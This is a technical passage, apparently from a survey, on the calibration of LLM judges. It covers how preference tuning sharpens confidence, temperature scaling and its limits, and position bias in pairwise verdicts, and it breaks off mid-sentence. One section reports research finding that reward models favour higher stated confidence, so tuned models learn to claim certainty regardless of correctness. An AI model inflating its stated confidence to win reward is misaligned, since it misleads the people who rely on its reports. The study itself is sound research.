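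For example, a reference model might give verdict A a probability of 0.70, which is log-odds of log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. If A's reward is 0.3 higher than B's and β is 0.1, tuning adds 3 to the log-odds, bringing them to 3.85 and the probability to 0.98. Yet a reward difference of 0.3 means only 57% of people would prefer A. If the reference model was calibrated, A is right 70% of the time, and the tuned model is overconfident by 28 percentage points.

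Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the compared pairs without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses that formula in reverse, treating β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) as the reward that a DPO model has implicitly learned.

### When tuning acts like a temperature change

How much harm this does depends on how the reward differences relate to the original probabilities. Suppose every reward difference is proportional to the original log-odds, so that r(A) − r(B) = k × L, where L is the reference model's log-odds. After tuning, the log-odds are

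L + kL/β = (1 + k/β) × L

Every log-odds value grows by the same factor, as it would if someone divided a model's logits by a temperature of β/(β + k), which is below 1 and so makes the probabilities more extreme. In the example, the factor is about 4.5, so dividing the tuned model's logits by 4.5 would bring 0.98 back to 0.70. The order of the verdicts doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC. Anthropic researchers reported in 2022 that a single temperature largely repaired the calibration of one RLHF model.

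If the reward differences aren't proportional to the log-odds, no single temperature can undo the tuning. Suppose the reference model gives one verdict a probability of 0.90 and another 0.60, and the reward differences in their favour are 0.05 and 0.3. With β at 0.1, the tuned probabilities are 0.94 and 0.97. The second verdict now has the higher probability, and dividing both log-odds by the same temperature can't restore the original order.

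The reward can also favour the less likely option. If the verdict is again 0.70 for A but the reward favours B by 0.3, perhaps because people like B's style, the log-odds fall from 0.85 to −2.15 and the tuned model picks B with 90% confidence. This is much worse for a pruning rule than inflated confidence in A, because a threshold of 90% would delete the option that was more likely to be correct.

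The derivation assumes that training reaches the optimum, and it applies only to the responses that the reward model scores, which are mostly whole chat replies rather than single-letter verdicts. Any shift in a judge's verdict token is therefore probably a side effect of training on other text, and the formula can't predict the size of the shift.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that this side effect does occur. They start from preference collapse, in which a tuned model favours the preferred response more strongly than people do:

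π(preferred) / (π(preferred) + π(other)) > P(people prefer it)

The formula above shows how easily this happens. If the reference model rates two responses as equally likely, 57% of people prefer one of them, and β is 0.1, the tuned model produces the preferred response 95% of the time when choosing between the two. It would produce that response 57% of the time only if β were 1. Xiao and colleagues propose that the same tendency spreads to multiple-choice questions, where a tuned model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct.

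Xiao and colleagues measured ECEs between 0.16 and 0.20 in three DPO-tuned models, on a mix of general, medical and science questions that the models answered correctly about 62% of the time. But they deliberately picked poorly calibrated models, and they mention that Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated in their tests. Their figures therefore show how large the problem can get after DPO, but not how large it usually is.

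*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it tested one model, Mistral-7B, at successive stages of training. It compared the base model, a version trained to reproduce example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. This suggests that the DPO step caused the miscalibration, at least in one family of small models.

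### Imitation and reward pull in different directions

The reason SFT does less damage lies in what it rewards. Imagine a large group of comparisons that all look alike to a judge, and suppose that A is right in 70% of them. SFT on the correct verdicts maximizes the average log probability of the right letter. If p is the probability the judge gives to A, that average is

0.7 log(p) + 0.3 log(1 − p)

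which is highest at p = 0.7. The judge does best by reporting the true frequency.

Now reward the judge with 1 point for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

Training keeps raising p, the judge's probability of answering A, until it reaches 1, because a judge that always answers A gets more reward on average than one that answers A 70% of the time. The judge becomes more certain without learning anything new about which answers are right. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 barely limits this. The expected reward difference between the letters is 0.4, so the log-odds of A rise by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and p goes from 0.7 to 0.99.

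This kind of sharpening is fairly harmless, though. If the starting model was calibrated, the expected reward difference is larger for more confident verdicts, so tuning keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence. For close calls, the difference is also roughly proportional to the log-odds, so tuning acts much like a change of temperature.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared the two kinds of training on identical data. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B with SFT, one with DPO and one with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They measured logit confidence on seven tasks. On four, the model picked a label. On the other three, which included the school maths problems in GSM8K, it wrote an answer and was then prompted to say, yes or no, whether the answer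 was correct.

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.773 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.897 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.799 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.629 |

SFT clearly did best on both calibration and discrimination. ECE also fell after GRPO and DPO, partly because accuracy rose, and GRPO left the AUROC almost unchanged, so Xie and colleagues go too far when they write in their abstract that these two methods degraded the reliability of confidence. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that SFT can undo overconfidence but gives little evidence of how much of it the earlier training caused.

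DPO lowered discrimination, most of all on GSM8K, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629 even though ECE fell from 0.069 to 0.047, which looks like an improvement. The model solved about 94% of these problems, so the AUROC depends on a small number of wrong answers.

In the same study, Xie and colleagues had the model look up extra documents whenever its confidence in an answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of lookups only from 25.0% to 30.6% in the starting model, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. A judge with similarly sharpened probabilities would discard nearly the same options at most thresholds, so a developer would have to tune the threshold among values very close to 100%.

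### Training on answers that a program can check

Reasoning models often learn from verifiable rewards, where a program rather than a reward model checks whether the final answer is correct. This isn't preference tuning, but many current judges have gone through it. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO and tracked its confidence on AIME24, a set of competition problems. Accuracy improved, but average confidence rose more, from about 0.88 to above 0.98. ECE measured only over the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

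The variance of the model's confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, which leaves a threshold less room to separate good answers from bad. But Ma and colleagues don't report how AUROC changed during this run, and closely spaced confidence values can still rank answers correctly. AIME24 has only 30 problems, although the team sampled eight answers to each.

Their explanation is a proof that, without a term that keeps the output varied, the best solution puts all its probability on a single correct response. This claim is stronger than the argument supports, since a model that spread its probability over several correct responses would earn the same reward. The distinction hardly matters for a judge, because when only one letter is correct, the model must put all its probability on that letter to earn full reward.

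*Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, describes the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model: standard reinforcement learning made calibration worse than in the base model, and adding a reward for calibrated confidence reversed this.

### Why stated confidence rises too

None of this explains verbalized confidence, because the stated percentage is part of the response, and sharpening the probabilities doesn't by itself favour "95%" over "60%". Leng and colleagues looked for the cause in the reward models.

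They first compared two pairs of models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. One pair was a Llama-3-8B model before and after PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and the other was Tulu-2-7B before and after DPO. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings covered a broad range before tuning, but most were near the top afterward.

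They then gave reward models pairs of responses from RewardBench, in which one response is known to be better, and attached made-up confidence scores. There were four versions of the test:

- The original responses, with no confidence score.
- The better response with a low score (0 to 3) and the worse one with a high score (7 to 10).
- The better response twice, once with a high score and once with a low one.
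- The worse response twice, once with a high score and once with a low one.

The reward models were good at picking the better response in the original pairs. When the text was identical, they consistently preferred the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the response was bad. With the scores reversed, they chose the worse response much more often. So a language model trained on these rewards can get a higher reward by claiming to be sure, without improving its answer.

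For Llama3-8B, ECE was lower after ordinary PPO in nine of twelve test settings, although Leng and colleagues write that PPO raised it. ECE seems to have fallen because accuracy improved. On CommonsenseQA without written reasoning, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4% and ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173. The model's average stated confidence still rose slightly, from about 92.6% to 93.7%, if it was overconfident at every confidence level. For Mistral-7B, ECE changed by less than 0.015 on GSM8K, SciQ and CommonsenseQA.

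A variant of the experiment is much stronger evidence for the mechanism. The ordinary PPO training prompts contained no requests for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias had little opportunity to affect training. In the variant, a quarter of the single-turn prompts included such a request, and the reward model stayed the same. Llama3-8B's stated confidence on CommonsenseQA then rose to nearly 100%, and its AUROC fell to 0.511, from 0.589 before any PPO. On GSM8K without written reasoning, it solved 10% of the problems, but its stated confidence was apparently 100% for every answer, and its AUROC was exactly 0.5. The effect was weaker in Mistral-7B.

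A judge whose training included requests for confidence may have learned to give the highest number regardless of the case, so a confidence threshold for discarding options would not filter out its unreliable judgments. Reward models are also pointwise judges, so if a pipeline uses one to choose among candidate answers, a candidate that ends with "Confidence: 9" could beat the same answer with "Confidence: 2". Developers can avoid this by removing such statements before judging, although a confident tone in the rest of the answer might have a similar effect.

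### Confidence in its own answers

The chat format adds to the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the tuned models a question with one of its four possible answers and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They presented each answer both as something the user had written and as the model's own earlier reply. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 15.8 points for the probability of the token "true", 18.1 points for a stated percentage, and 26.8 points for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

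The answer was the same both times, so its quality can't explain the difference. Calibration was also worse, with average ECE higher by 0.098 to 0.261 depending on the measure. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

Judges usually receive the candidates in a user message, so they should not show this bias towards the candidates. But if a pipeline asks for a verdict and then asks in the next turn how confident the judge is, the judge is rating its own earlier answer, which is the condition that inflated confidence in the experiment. A developer could instead start a new conversation and present the verdict as someone else's claim. This requires another call, and its effect on pairwise verdicts is untested.

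### Reasoning models sometimes do better

Some post-trained models state their confidence better than others. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families on six sets of questions. The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

On TriviaQA, for instance, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was right 71.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.129. It put more than 80% of its answers in two confidence ranges, centred on 85% and 95%. R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model built on the same base, was right about as often (72.7%) but had an ECE of 0.042. Higher accuracy doesn't always explain better calibration. On another set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 scored seven points below its non-reasoning counterpart but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246)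 and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to the content of the reasoning. A model that considers alternatives and backtracks can lower its confidence when a rival answer looks plausible and raise it after ruling that answer out. Calibration got significantly worse when they removed these steps from the reasoning, and improved when they gave ordinary models examples of such reasoning to imitate. Telling a model to think explicitly about its confidence helped only a little.

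These results may be compatible with the damage that Ma and colleagues found. Yoon's comparison was between two groups of post-trained models and included no base model, while Ma's team ran Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode switched off. It is quite possible that reinforcement learning makes a model's probabilities more extreme, but that the reasoning it teaches helps the model state a reasonable confidence level.

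Pruning depends most on confidence being higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and the gain there is smaller. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, R1-Distill-Qwen had a much better Brier score than Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.305 against 0.416). But its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was only slightly higher (0.537 against 0.522), and both models were barely better than chance.

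### How far this carries over to judges

Nearly all of these experiments test models that answer questions. No published study seems to compare a pairwise judge's confidence on the same pairs before and after preference tuning. For example, the 14 judges that Tian and colleagues tested on JudgeBench were all finished releases, with no base versions for comparison.

The closest evidence comes from another part of the work by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. They asked base and post-trained models whether a supplied answer to an MMLU question was correct, and measured the probability of "true". This is pointwise judging with logit confidence. The table gives the ECE for this task and for answering the question directly. Both tasks were run without the chat template, so that the base and post-trained models received the same kind of prompt.

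| Model | Answering, base | Answering, post-trained | Judging, base | Judging, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.191 | 0.280 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.074 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.164 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.021 | 0.578 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.043 | 0.240 |

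Judging got worse in all six models, as answering did. The stated percentages were even further off. With the chat template, Qwen3 4B's stated percentages had an ECE of 0.654. Only a quarter of the supplied answers were correct, so if the model was overconfident throughout, it gave four answers that couldn't all be right an average confidence of about 90% each.

However, a judge that says "true" too readily mostly errs by keeping options it should discard, which wastes computation but doesn't cause false prunes. The dangerous error when discarding options is a confident "false" about the correct answer, and an ECE over all four options doesn't show how often that happened. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also report no AUROC, so the post-trained models may have ranked the answers at least as well as the base models did.

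The results may also not transfer fully to pairwise judging. If the task is to predict which response people will like, preference tuning teaches a relevant skill, so the reward differences may follow the right verdicts fairly closely and tuning would act more like a change of temperature. But tuning could raise confidence in the wrong verdicts if the task is to find the correct proof and people tend to reward a polished one. The judges in the previous section were overconfident in both kinds of task, but without results for their base versions, we can't tell how much of that came from tuning and how much from the difficulty of the comparisons.

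It is clearer that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a judge overconfident. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) tuned judges with a reward based on the Brier score, and they were better calibrated than judges that were only prompted. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) was rewarded for both correct rankings and calibrated scores, and its calibration kept improving after its accuracy levelled off. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), Llama-3-8B models trained to predict a judge's scores for their own responses were better calibrated than the base model in all eight test conditions. What is rewarded evidently matters more than whether reinforcement learning is used.

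The missing experiment would be easy to run, because Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 all come in base and post-trained versions. A researcher could show both versions the same labelled pairs and read the probabilities of "A" and "B". With a family that also publishes its SFT checkpoint, the researcher could separate the effect of preference tuning from the rest of post-training. The results should include AUROC as well as ECE, to show whether tuning changes how a judge's verdicts rank by confidence or only makes its probabilities more extreme.

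## Can temperature scaling repair a judge's confidence?

If preference tuning has only made a judge's probabilities more extreme, a developer can make them less extreme with temperature scaling, which adjusts them using a single number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularized this method for repairing overconfident neural networks and found that it was often the most effective one. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a 1958 test that the statistician David Cox devised for yes/no forecasts.

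Temperature scaling can bring a judge's confidence close to its accuracy, at least on verdicts like those the developer has labelled, but it can't make a pairwise judge's confidence better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

### Fitting the temperature

The method has three steps:

1. Collect verdicts for which the right answer is known, and record the judge's logits for "A" and "B".
2. Find the temperature T at which the judge gives the right answers the highest probability overall.
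3. From then on, divide the judge's logits by T before converting them to probabilities.

For a pairwise judge, only the difference between the two logits matters:

P_T(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_B − z_A) / T))

A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes it towards 0% or 100%. The usual way to choose T is to minimize the negative log-likelihood on the N labelled verdicts:

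L(T) = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log P_T(right answerᵢ)

This loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A wrong verdict at 99% confidence adds 4.6 to the sum, while a wrong verdict at 86% adds 2.0. A right verdict adds 0.01 at 99% and 0.15 at 86%. Lowering the confidence of a group of verdicts from 99% to 86% therefore reduces the loss if more than about 5% of them are wrong.

Suppose the best temperature is T = 2.5. A raw confidence of 95% corresponds to log-odds of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Dividing by 2.5 gives 1.18, which is a probability of 76%. A raw confidence of 99% becomes 86%. A pipeline that discards options at 95% confidence would now discard an option only if its raw log-odds were at least 2.94 × 2.5 = 7.36, which is a raw probability of 99.94%.

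A single temperature can't always correct every level of confidence. The overconfident judge in the earlier example gave 99% to verdicts that were right 90% of the time and 90% to verdicts that were right 60% of the time. The best temperature for it is about 2.6, which turns 99% into 85% and 90% into 70%. The ECE falls from 0.195 to 0.07, but the judge is now underconfident in the first group of verdicts and still overconfident in the second. A rule that discards options only when the judge is at least 90% confident would discard nothing, even though verdicts in the first group are right 90% of the time.

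### Why the order of verdicts stays the same

Write p for the judge's raw confidence in a two-way verdict. Scaling replaces it with

g(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−log(p / (1 − p)) / T))

A verdict with a higher p also has higher log-odds. Dividing all the log-odds by the same positive number keeps them in order, and so does converting them back to probabilities. g is therefore strictly increasing, so it never swaps two verdicts or creates a tie, and AUROC stays exactly the same. Afrin and Shihab (2026) state the general version, for any strictly increasing correction, in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*.

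The same argument applies to a search that ranks options within one comparison and keeps the top K. Dividing all their logits by T doesn't change their order, so the search discards the same options as before.

A fixed threshold behaves differently after scaling only because the confidence values have changed. Discarding at a scaled confidence of 95% is the same rule as discarding at a raw confidence of 99.94%. Scaling helps developers choose the right threshold, but any set of deletions they can get with a scaled threshold is also possible with a raw one.

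However, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by top probability when the judge chooses among more than two options, which matters if a pipeline compares those probabilities across cases. Suppose a judge gives four options 61%, 13%, 13% and 13% in one case, and 55%, 43%, 1% and 1% in another. The first case has the higher top probability, but at T = 2.5 the top probabilities become 38% and 43%, so the second case ranks higher. Raising the temperature moves probability from the top option to the others, and the top option loses more in the first case because it has three substantial competitors instead of one. The top option in each case stays the same, but the change in ranking can raise or lower the AUROC across cases.

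Scaling can also change the result when a pipeline combines several judges, because it reduces the influence of overconfident judges. *Who can we trust?* (2026) tests a method that fits a separate temperature for each judge on each aspect of quality, then combines the judges' pairwise probabilities into one ranking.

### Results on tuned models

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) reports the best-known result for a preference-tuned model. An Anthropic model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless gave badly calibrated probabilities, but dividing its logits by a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different evaluations. The paper calls this a quick experiment and warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't undo. Developers have since made reinforcement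 learning a much larger part of training, so the result is weak evidence about current judges.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tests a task closer to judging. Six open-weight models decided whether to flag content as unsafe, on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured calibration on the other half. All six models were overconfident, and scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It did not change their decisions or the order of their confidences.

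The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A temperature of 9 lowers a raw confidence of 99% to 62%. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) fitted a temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on two-choice questions about latitude, and *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) fitted 1.75 for a small classifier trained to mark answers. Because the temperatures vary this much, a developer can't reuse one that was fitted to another judge.

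### Scaling a stated percentage

A stated percentage comes without logits, but a developer can convert it to log-odds and divide those by T. If s is the stated confidence as a fraction, the scaled value is g(s), using the same g as before. At T = 2.5, a stated 95% again becomes 76%.

*Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024), which proposed this conversion, also describes the tempting mistake of treating the stated probabilities as logits and putting them through the softmax function. This turns 95% and 5% into 71% and 29% before any temperature scaling, and even 100% becomes only 73%.

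In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix an overconfident model with the correct conversion. Selective prediction means accepting only the answers whose confidence passes a threshold. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers alone, then tested it on medical exam questions, where it was right a little under 60% of the time. They wanted a threshold at which 75% of the accepted answers would be right. But only 66.6% of the answers given 100% confidence were right, so no such threshold existed.

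The fitted temperature was about 47.9, which lowered a stated confidence of 100% to 62%. This is much closer to the 66.6% of top-ranked answers that were right. But the same answers stayed at the top after scaling, so their accuracy did not change and the target was still not met.

Luo and colleagues also compared two ways of training a model's confidence. One uses the Brier score to reward calibration, and the other rewards the model for giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. On questions like those in training, the model trained for calibration had an ECE of 0.05, against 0.24 for the one trained for ranking. But of the 10% of answers in which each model was most confident, the calibration-trained model got 53.5% right and the ranking-trained model got 66.0%. A pipeline that acts only on the judge's most confident verdicts would do better with the ranking-trained model,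 despite its worse ECE.

On the medical questions in the test set, the model trained for ranking met the 75% target, with about 30 of its 38 accepted answers correct. The model trained for calibration narrowly missed the target, with 13 of 18 correct. Both results are based on very few accepted answers.

These models were answering questions, but the same applies to judges whose stated confidence has an AUROC near 0.5, like those Badshah and colleagues tested. Scaling could give such a judge an excellent ECE by moving all its percentages close to its average accuracy, but it would then be no more useful for pruning than the constant judge.

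### Verdicts that need different temperatures

A single temperature gives two verdicts with the same raw confidence the same scaled confidence, even if one comparison was easy and the other hard. If the judge is right more often on easy comparisons at that raw confidence, the scaled value can't be accurate for both. A temperature fitted on the first round of a knockout may therefore be too low for the last round if the comparisons there are harder.

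The two verdicts can differ in reliability as well. In Hu's test, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 92% of the harmful items but also 85% of the benign ones. With equal numbers of harmful and benign items, about 52% of its flags were right, compared with about 66% of its decisions not to flag. Temperature scaling lowers its confidence in both kinds of verdict but doesn't remove any of the false alarms.

Platt scaling, a related method, adds a constant to the scaled log-odds, which can correct a lean towards one answer. But the constant can reverse close verdicts, so the developer has to recheck accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the model's choice.

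The temperature can also vary from case to case. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) add a small network that predicts a temperature for each token from the language model's internal state. They train it on ordinary instructions and answers. The training raises the probability of the language model's top choice when that token is right, and pushes the probabilities towards being equal when it is wrong.

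On MMLU, this lowered the ECE of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.298 to 0.125, while a single temperature lowered it only to 0.270. The comparison is a little unfair to the single temperature, because Xie and colleagues fitted it on all the tokens of general text rather than on labelled multiple-choice answers.

An adaptive temperature is more interesting for pruning than a fixed one because it can change the order of verdicts. Two verdicts with the same raw confidence can get very different scaled confidences, so AUROC can improve or get worse. The study doesn't report AUROC, but it does report Brier scores, which reflect discrimination as well as calibration. For Llama-2-13B-Chat on TriviaQA, the adaptive method and the single temperature had almost the same ECE (0.061 and 0.065), but the adaptive method had the worse Brier score (0.200 against 0.185), so it probably separated right answers from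 wrong ones less well there.

### Moving to a new domain

How well a temperature works depends on how closely the labelled verdicts used to fit it match the ones the pipeline will produce. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured the effect of a mismatch by testing four preference-tuned models on multiple-choice questions. They chose models that were poorly calibrated, and calibrated each one once on general instructions and once on questions of the same kind as the test.

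They also tested their own method, CALM, which retrains the model instead of only correcting its output. CALM uses bilevel optimization, which nests one optimization problem inside another. The inner problem trains the model's weights to predict the right answers, given a scaling factor and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. The outer problem adjusts these factors and offsets to spread out the model's probabilities on held-out questions, which don't need labels. The probabilities can't all become equal because the weights must still fit the training answers.

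Solving this exactly would require second derivatives over billions of weights. CALM instead takes a few trial training steps to estimate how far the weights are from the inner optimum, and uses that estimate to coordinate the two problems.

| Model | ECE before | One T, general data | CALM, general data | One T, matching data | CALM, matching data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
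| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

With general data, a single temperature left two of the four models with worse calibration than no correction. CALM improved calibration on all four, but Mistral's accuracy dropped from 59.8% to 51.6%, a serious drawback in a judge that discards options. With matching data, the single temperature had a lower ECE than CALM on every model, and it can't reduce accuracy. So a developer who can label verdicts from their own pipeline has little reason to use CALM, which is more complicated. Jin and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it's unclear whether CALM makes right and wrong answers easier to separate.

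Temperature scaling works better when the change of domain is smaller. Xiao and colleagues fitted temperatures on three sets of multiple-choice questions and tested them on a fourth. ECE fell for all four models. For OLMo-2, however, it fell only from 0.133 to 0.116, compared with a fall from 0.156 to 0.067 on questions like those used for fitting.

Afrin and Shihab had thirteen judge models, most of them small, state the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, including school maths, summarization and code. Platt scaling fitted on one domain did harm in 34% of transfers to another. A temperature fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new domain did harm in 9%. Each transfer had only 24 test answers, so the individual results are noisy, but the study covered hundreds of transfers.

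Unlabelled data can't replace those labels. Two new domains could have texts and judge confidences that look identical, even though the judge's verdicts are right 95% of the time in one and 45% in the other. Any number a correction assigns will be off by at least 25 points in one of them. Afrin and Shihab prove that every method without labels from the new domain or further assumptions has this problem. The gap between the judge's accuracy in the old and new domains doesn't reliably predict whether a correction will fail, either. Its correlation with failure was only 0.25 in their main test and 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

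### Saturated probabilities and missing errors

Temperature scaling can't correct a probability that has been rounded to exactly 1, because its log-odds are infinite. With a temperature of 9, reaching a scaled threshold of 95% takes raw odds of 19⁹, or about 320 billion to one. A standard 32-bit number rounds the probability to 1 long before that, once the odds pass about 34 million to one. Developers can avoid the rounding by storing the logits, but this helps little if the judge states its conclusion before giving the verdict.

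A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so the developer has to replace it with a slightly lower value before scaling, and the fitted temperature depends on that value. The range of scaled values that Luo and colleagues report implies that they treated 100% as odds of roughly ten billion to one. If they had used a million to one, the fitted temperature would have been much lower than 47.9 for the same model and answers.

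A sample with no wrong verdicts causes the opposite problem. The loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fit pushes every confidence to 100%. Mattei and Loureiro point out that this is most likely when the labelled set is too small. A judge that is right 95% of the time has a 44% chance of making no mistakes in 16 verdicts, and an 8% chance in 50. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents scaling from raising the judge's confidence, but the developer needs more labelled verdicts, including some wrong ones, to find out how much to lower it.

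## What does averaging over the order of the options fix?

Judging each pair of options in both orders reveals position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. If two verdicts have the same raw confidence but one would change when the options were swapped, averaging over both orders can give them different confidences, while temperature scaling would leave them equal. Averaging can therefore change which verdicts have the highest confidence.

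### How large position bias is

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) showed three judges pairs of machine-written news summaries from the SummEval dataset. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and replied with a single letter for the first summary, the second or a tie. The table covers only the pairs on which swapping the order changed the verdict, and its percentages are shares of those pairs.

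| Judge | Pairs with a changed verdict | Picked the first both times | Picked the second both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 (26.8%) | 68 (47.9%) | 36 (25.4%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 (8.2%) | 273 (83.0%) | 29 (8.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 (0.1%) | 794 (87.4%) | 113 (12.4%) |

If the table covers 1,000 pairs, as the main experiment did, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second on 79% of all pairs, GPT-4o-mini on 27% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 7%. All three are small, cheap models, and two date from before 2026, so these figures are weak evidence about the largest current models. The judges also could not reason before answering, and two summaries of the same article are often about equally good, which gives order more influence.

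Zhang and colleagues also estimated the strength of each judge's bias. Their estimates imply that, leaving ties aside, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would pick the second of two equally good summaries 55% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-4o-mini and 99% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a knockout run by a judge as biased as Claude Haiku 4.5, a candidate's place in the prompt would usually matter more than its quality.

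In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 judges with the options in both orders. The bias varied widely in size and direction, with some judges favoring the first option and others the second, so a developer can't assume that one correction will work for every judge.

Random ordering is the cheapest precaution. It stops the bias from consistently helping the same candidate, but each individual verdict is as biased as before. To see why, let L₁ be the log-odds the judge gives option X when X stands first, and L₂ the log-odds it gives X when X stands second. Cai and colleagues model them as

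L₁ = d + b

L₂ = d − b

where d is the judge's preference for X itself and b is the advantage of standing first. (If the judge prefers the second place, b is negative.) From L₁ alone, nobody can tell a strong preference for X from a strong preference for the first place. With both orders, d is half the sum of L₁ and L₂, and b is half their difference.

The two verdicts contradict each other when b is larger than d in absolute value. A small position bias therefore affects only close comparisons, and a very large one leads to contradictory verdicts on almost every pair.

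### Swapping, averaging and permuting

The simplest fix is to judge each pair in both orders, accept the verdict if the judge picks the same option both times, and otherwise keep both options. This takes two passes instead of one and works with any judge, because it needs only the verdicts. However, it gives just two levels of confidence, so a narrow preference that holds in both orders counts as much as an overwhelming one.

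A second repair averages the probabilities, which also takes two passes but requires access to the judge's token probabilities. If p₁ is the probability of X when X stands first and p₂ is its probability when X stands second, the average is

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

and the judge's verdict is X if p̄ is above 0.5. Badshah and colleagues convert this average into an uncertainty score that they call Bidirectional Preference Entropy (BPE):

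BPE = −[p̄ log(p̄) + (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄)]

With natural logarithms, the score is 0.20 at p̄ = 0.95 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at p̄ = 0.5. It falls steadily as the larger of p̄ and 1 − p̄ rises, so it ranks verdicts exactly as the averaged confidence does. SCOPE accepts a verdict when its BPE is below a threshold.

When a judge chooses among K options at once, the options can appear in K! orders, so averaging over all of them takes 24 passes for four options and 40,320 for eight. Cyclic permutation takes only K passes. The first option moves to the end after each pass, until every option has been in every position once. But this mostly keeps the same neighbours together, so option 2 comes right after option 1 in all but one of the orders. If the judge compares each option with the one before it, some order effects will remain.

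### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Suppose a judge gives option X a probability of 0.95 when X is listed first and 0.30 when it is listed second. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.625. Averaging their log-odds (2.94 and −0.85) gives 1.05, which converts back to a probability of 0.74.

The two results differ because equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in probability. Here d is 1.05, which corresponds to a probability of 0.74, and b is 1.90. Adding b to the log-odds raises the probability by only 0.21, because 0.74 is already fairly close to 1, while subtracting b lowers it by 0.44. The average of the two probabilities is therefore below 0.74.

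Cai and colleagues prove that this always happens. Unless d or b is zero, the averaged probability is closer to ½ than the one from averaged log-odds:

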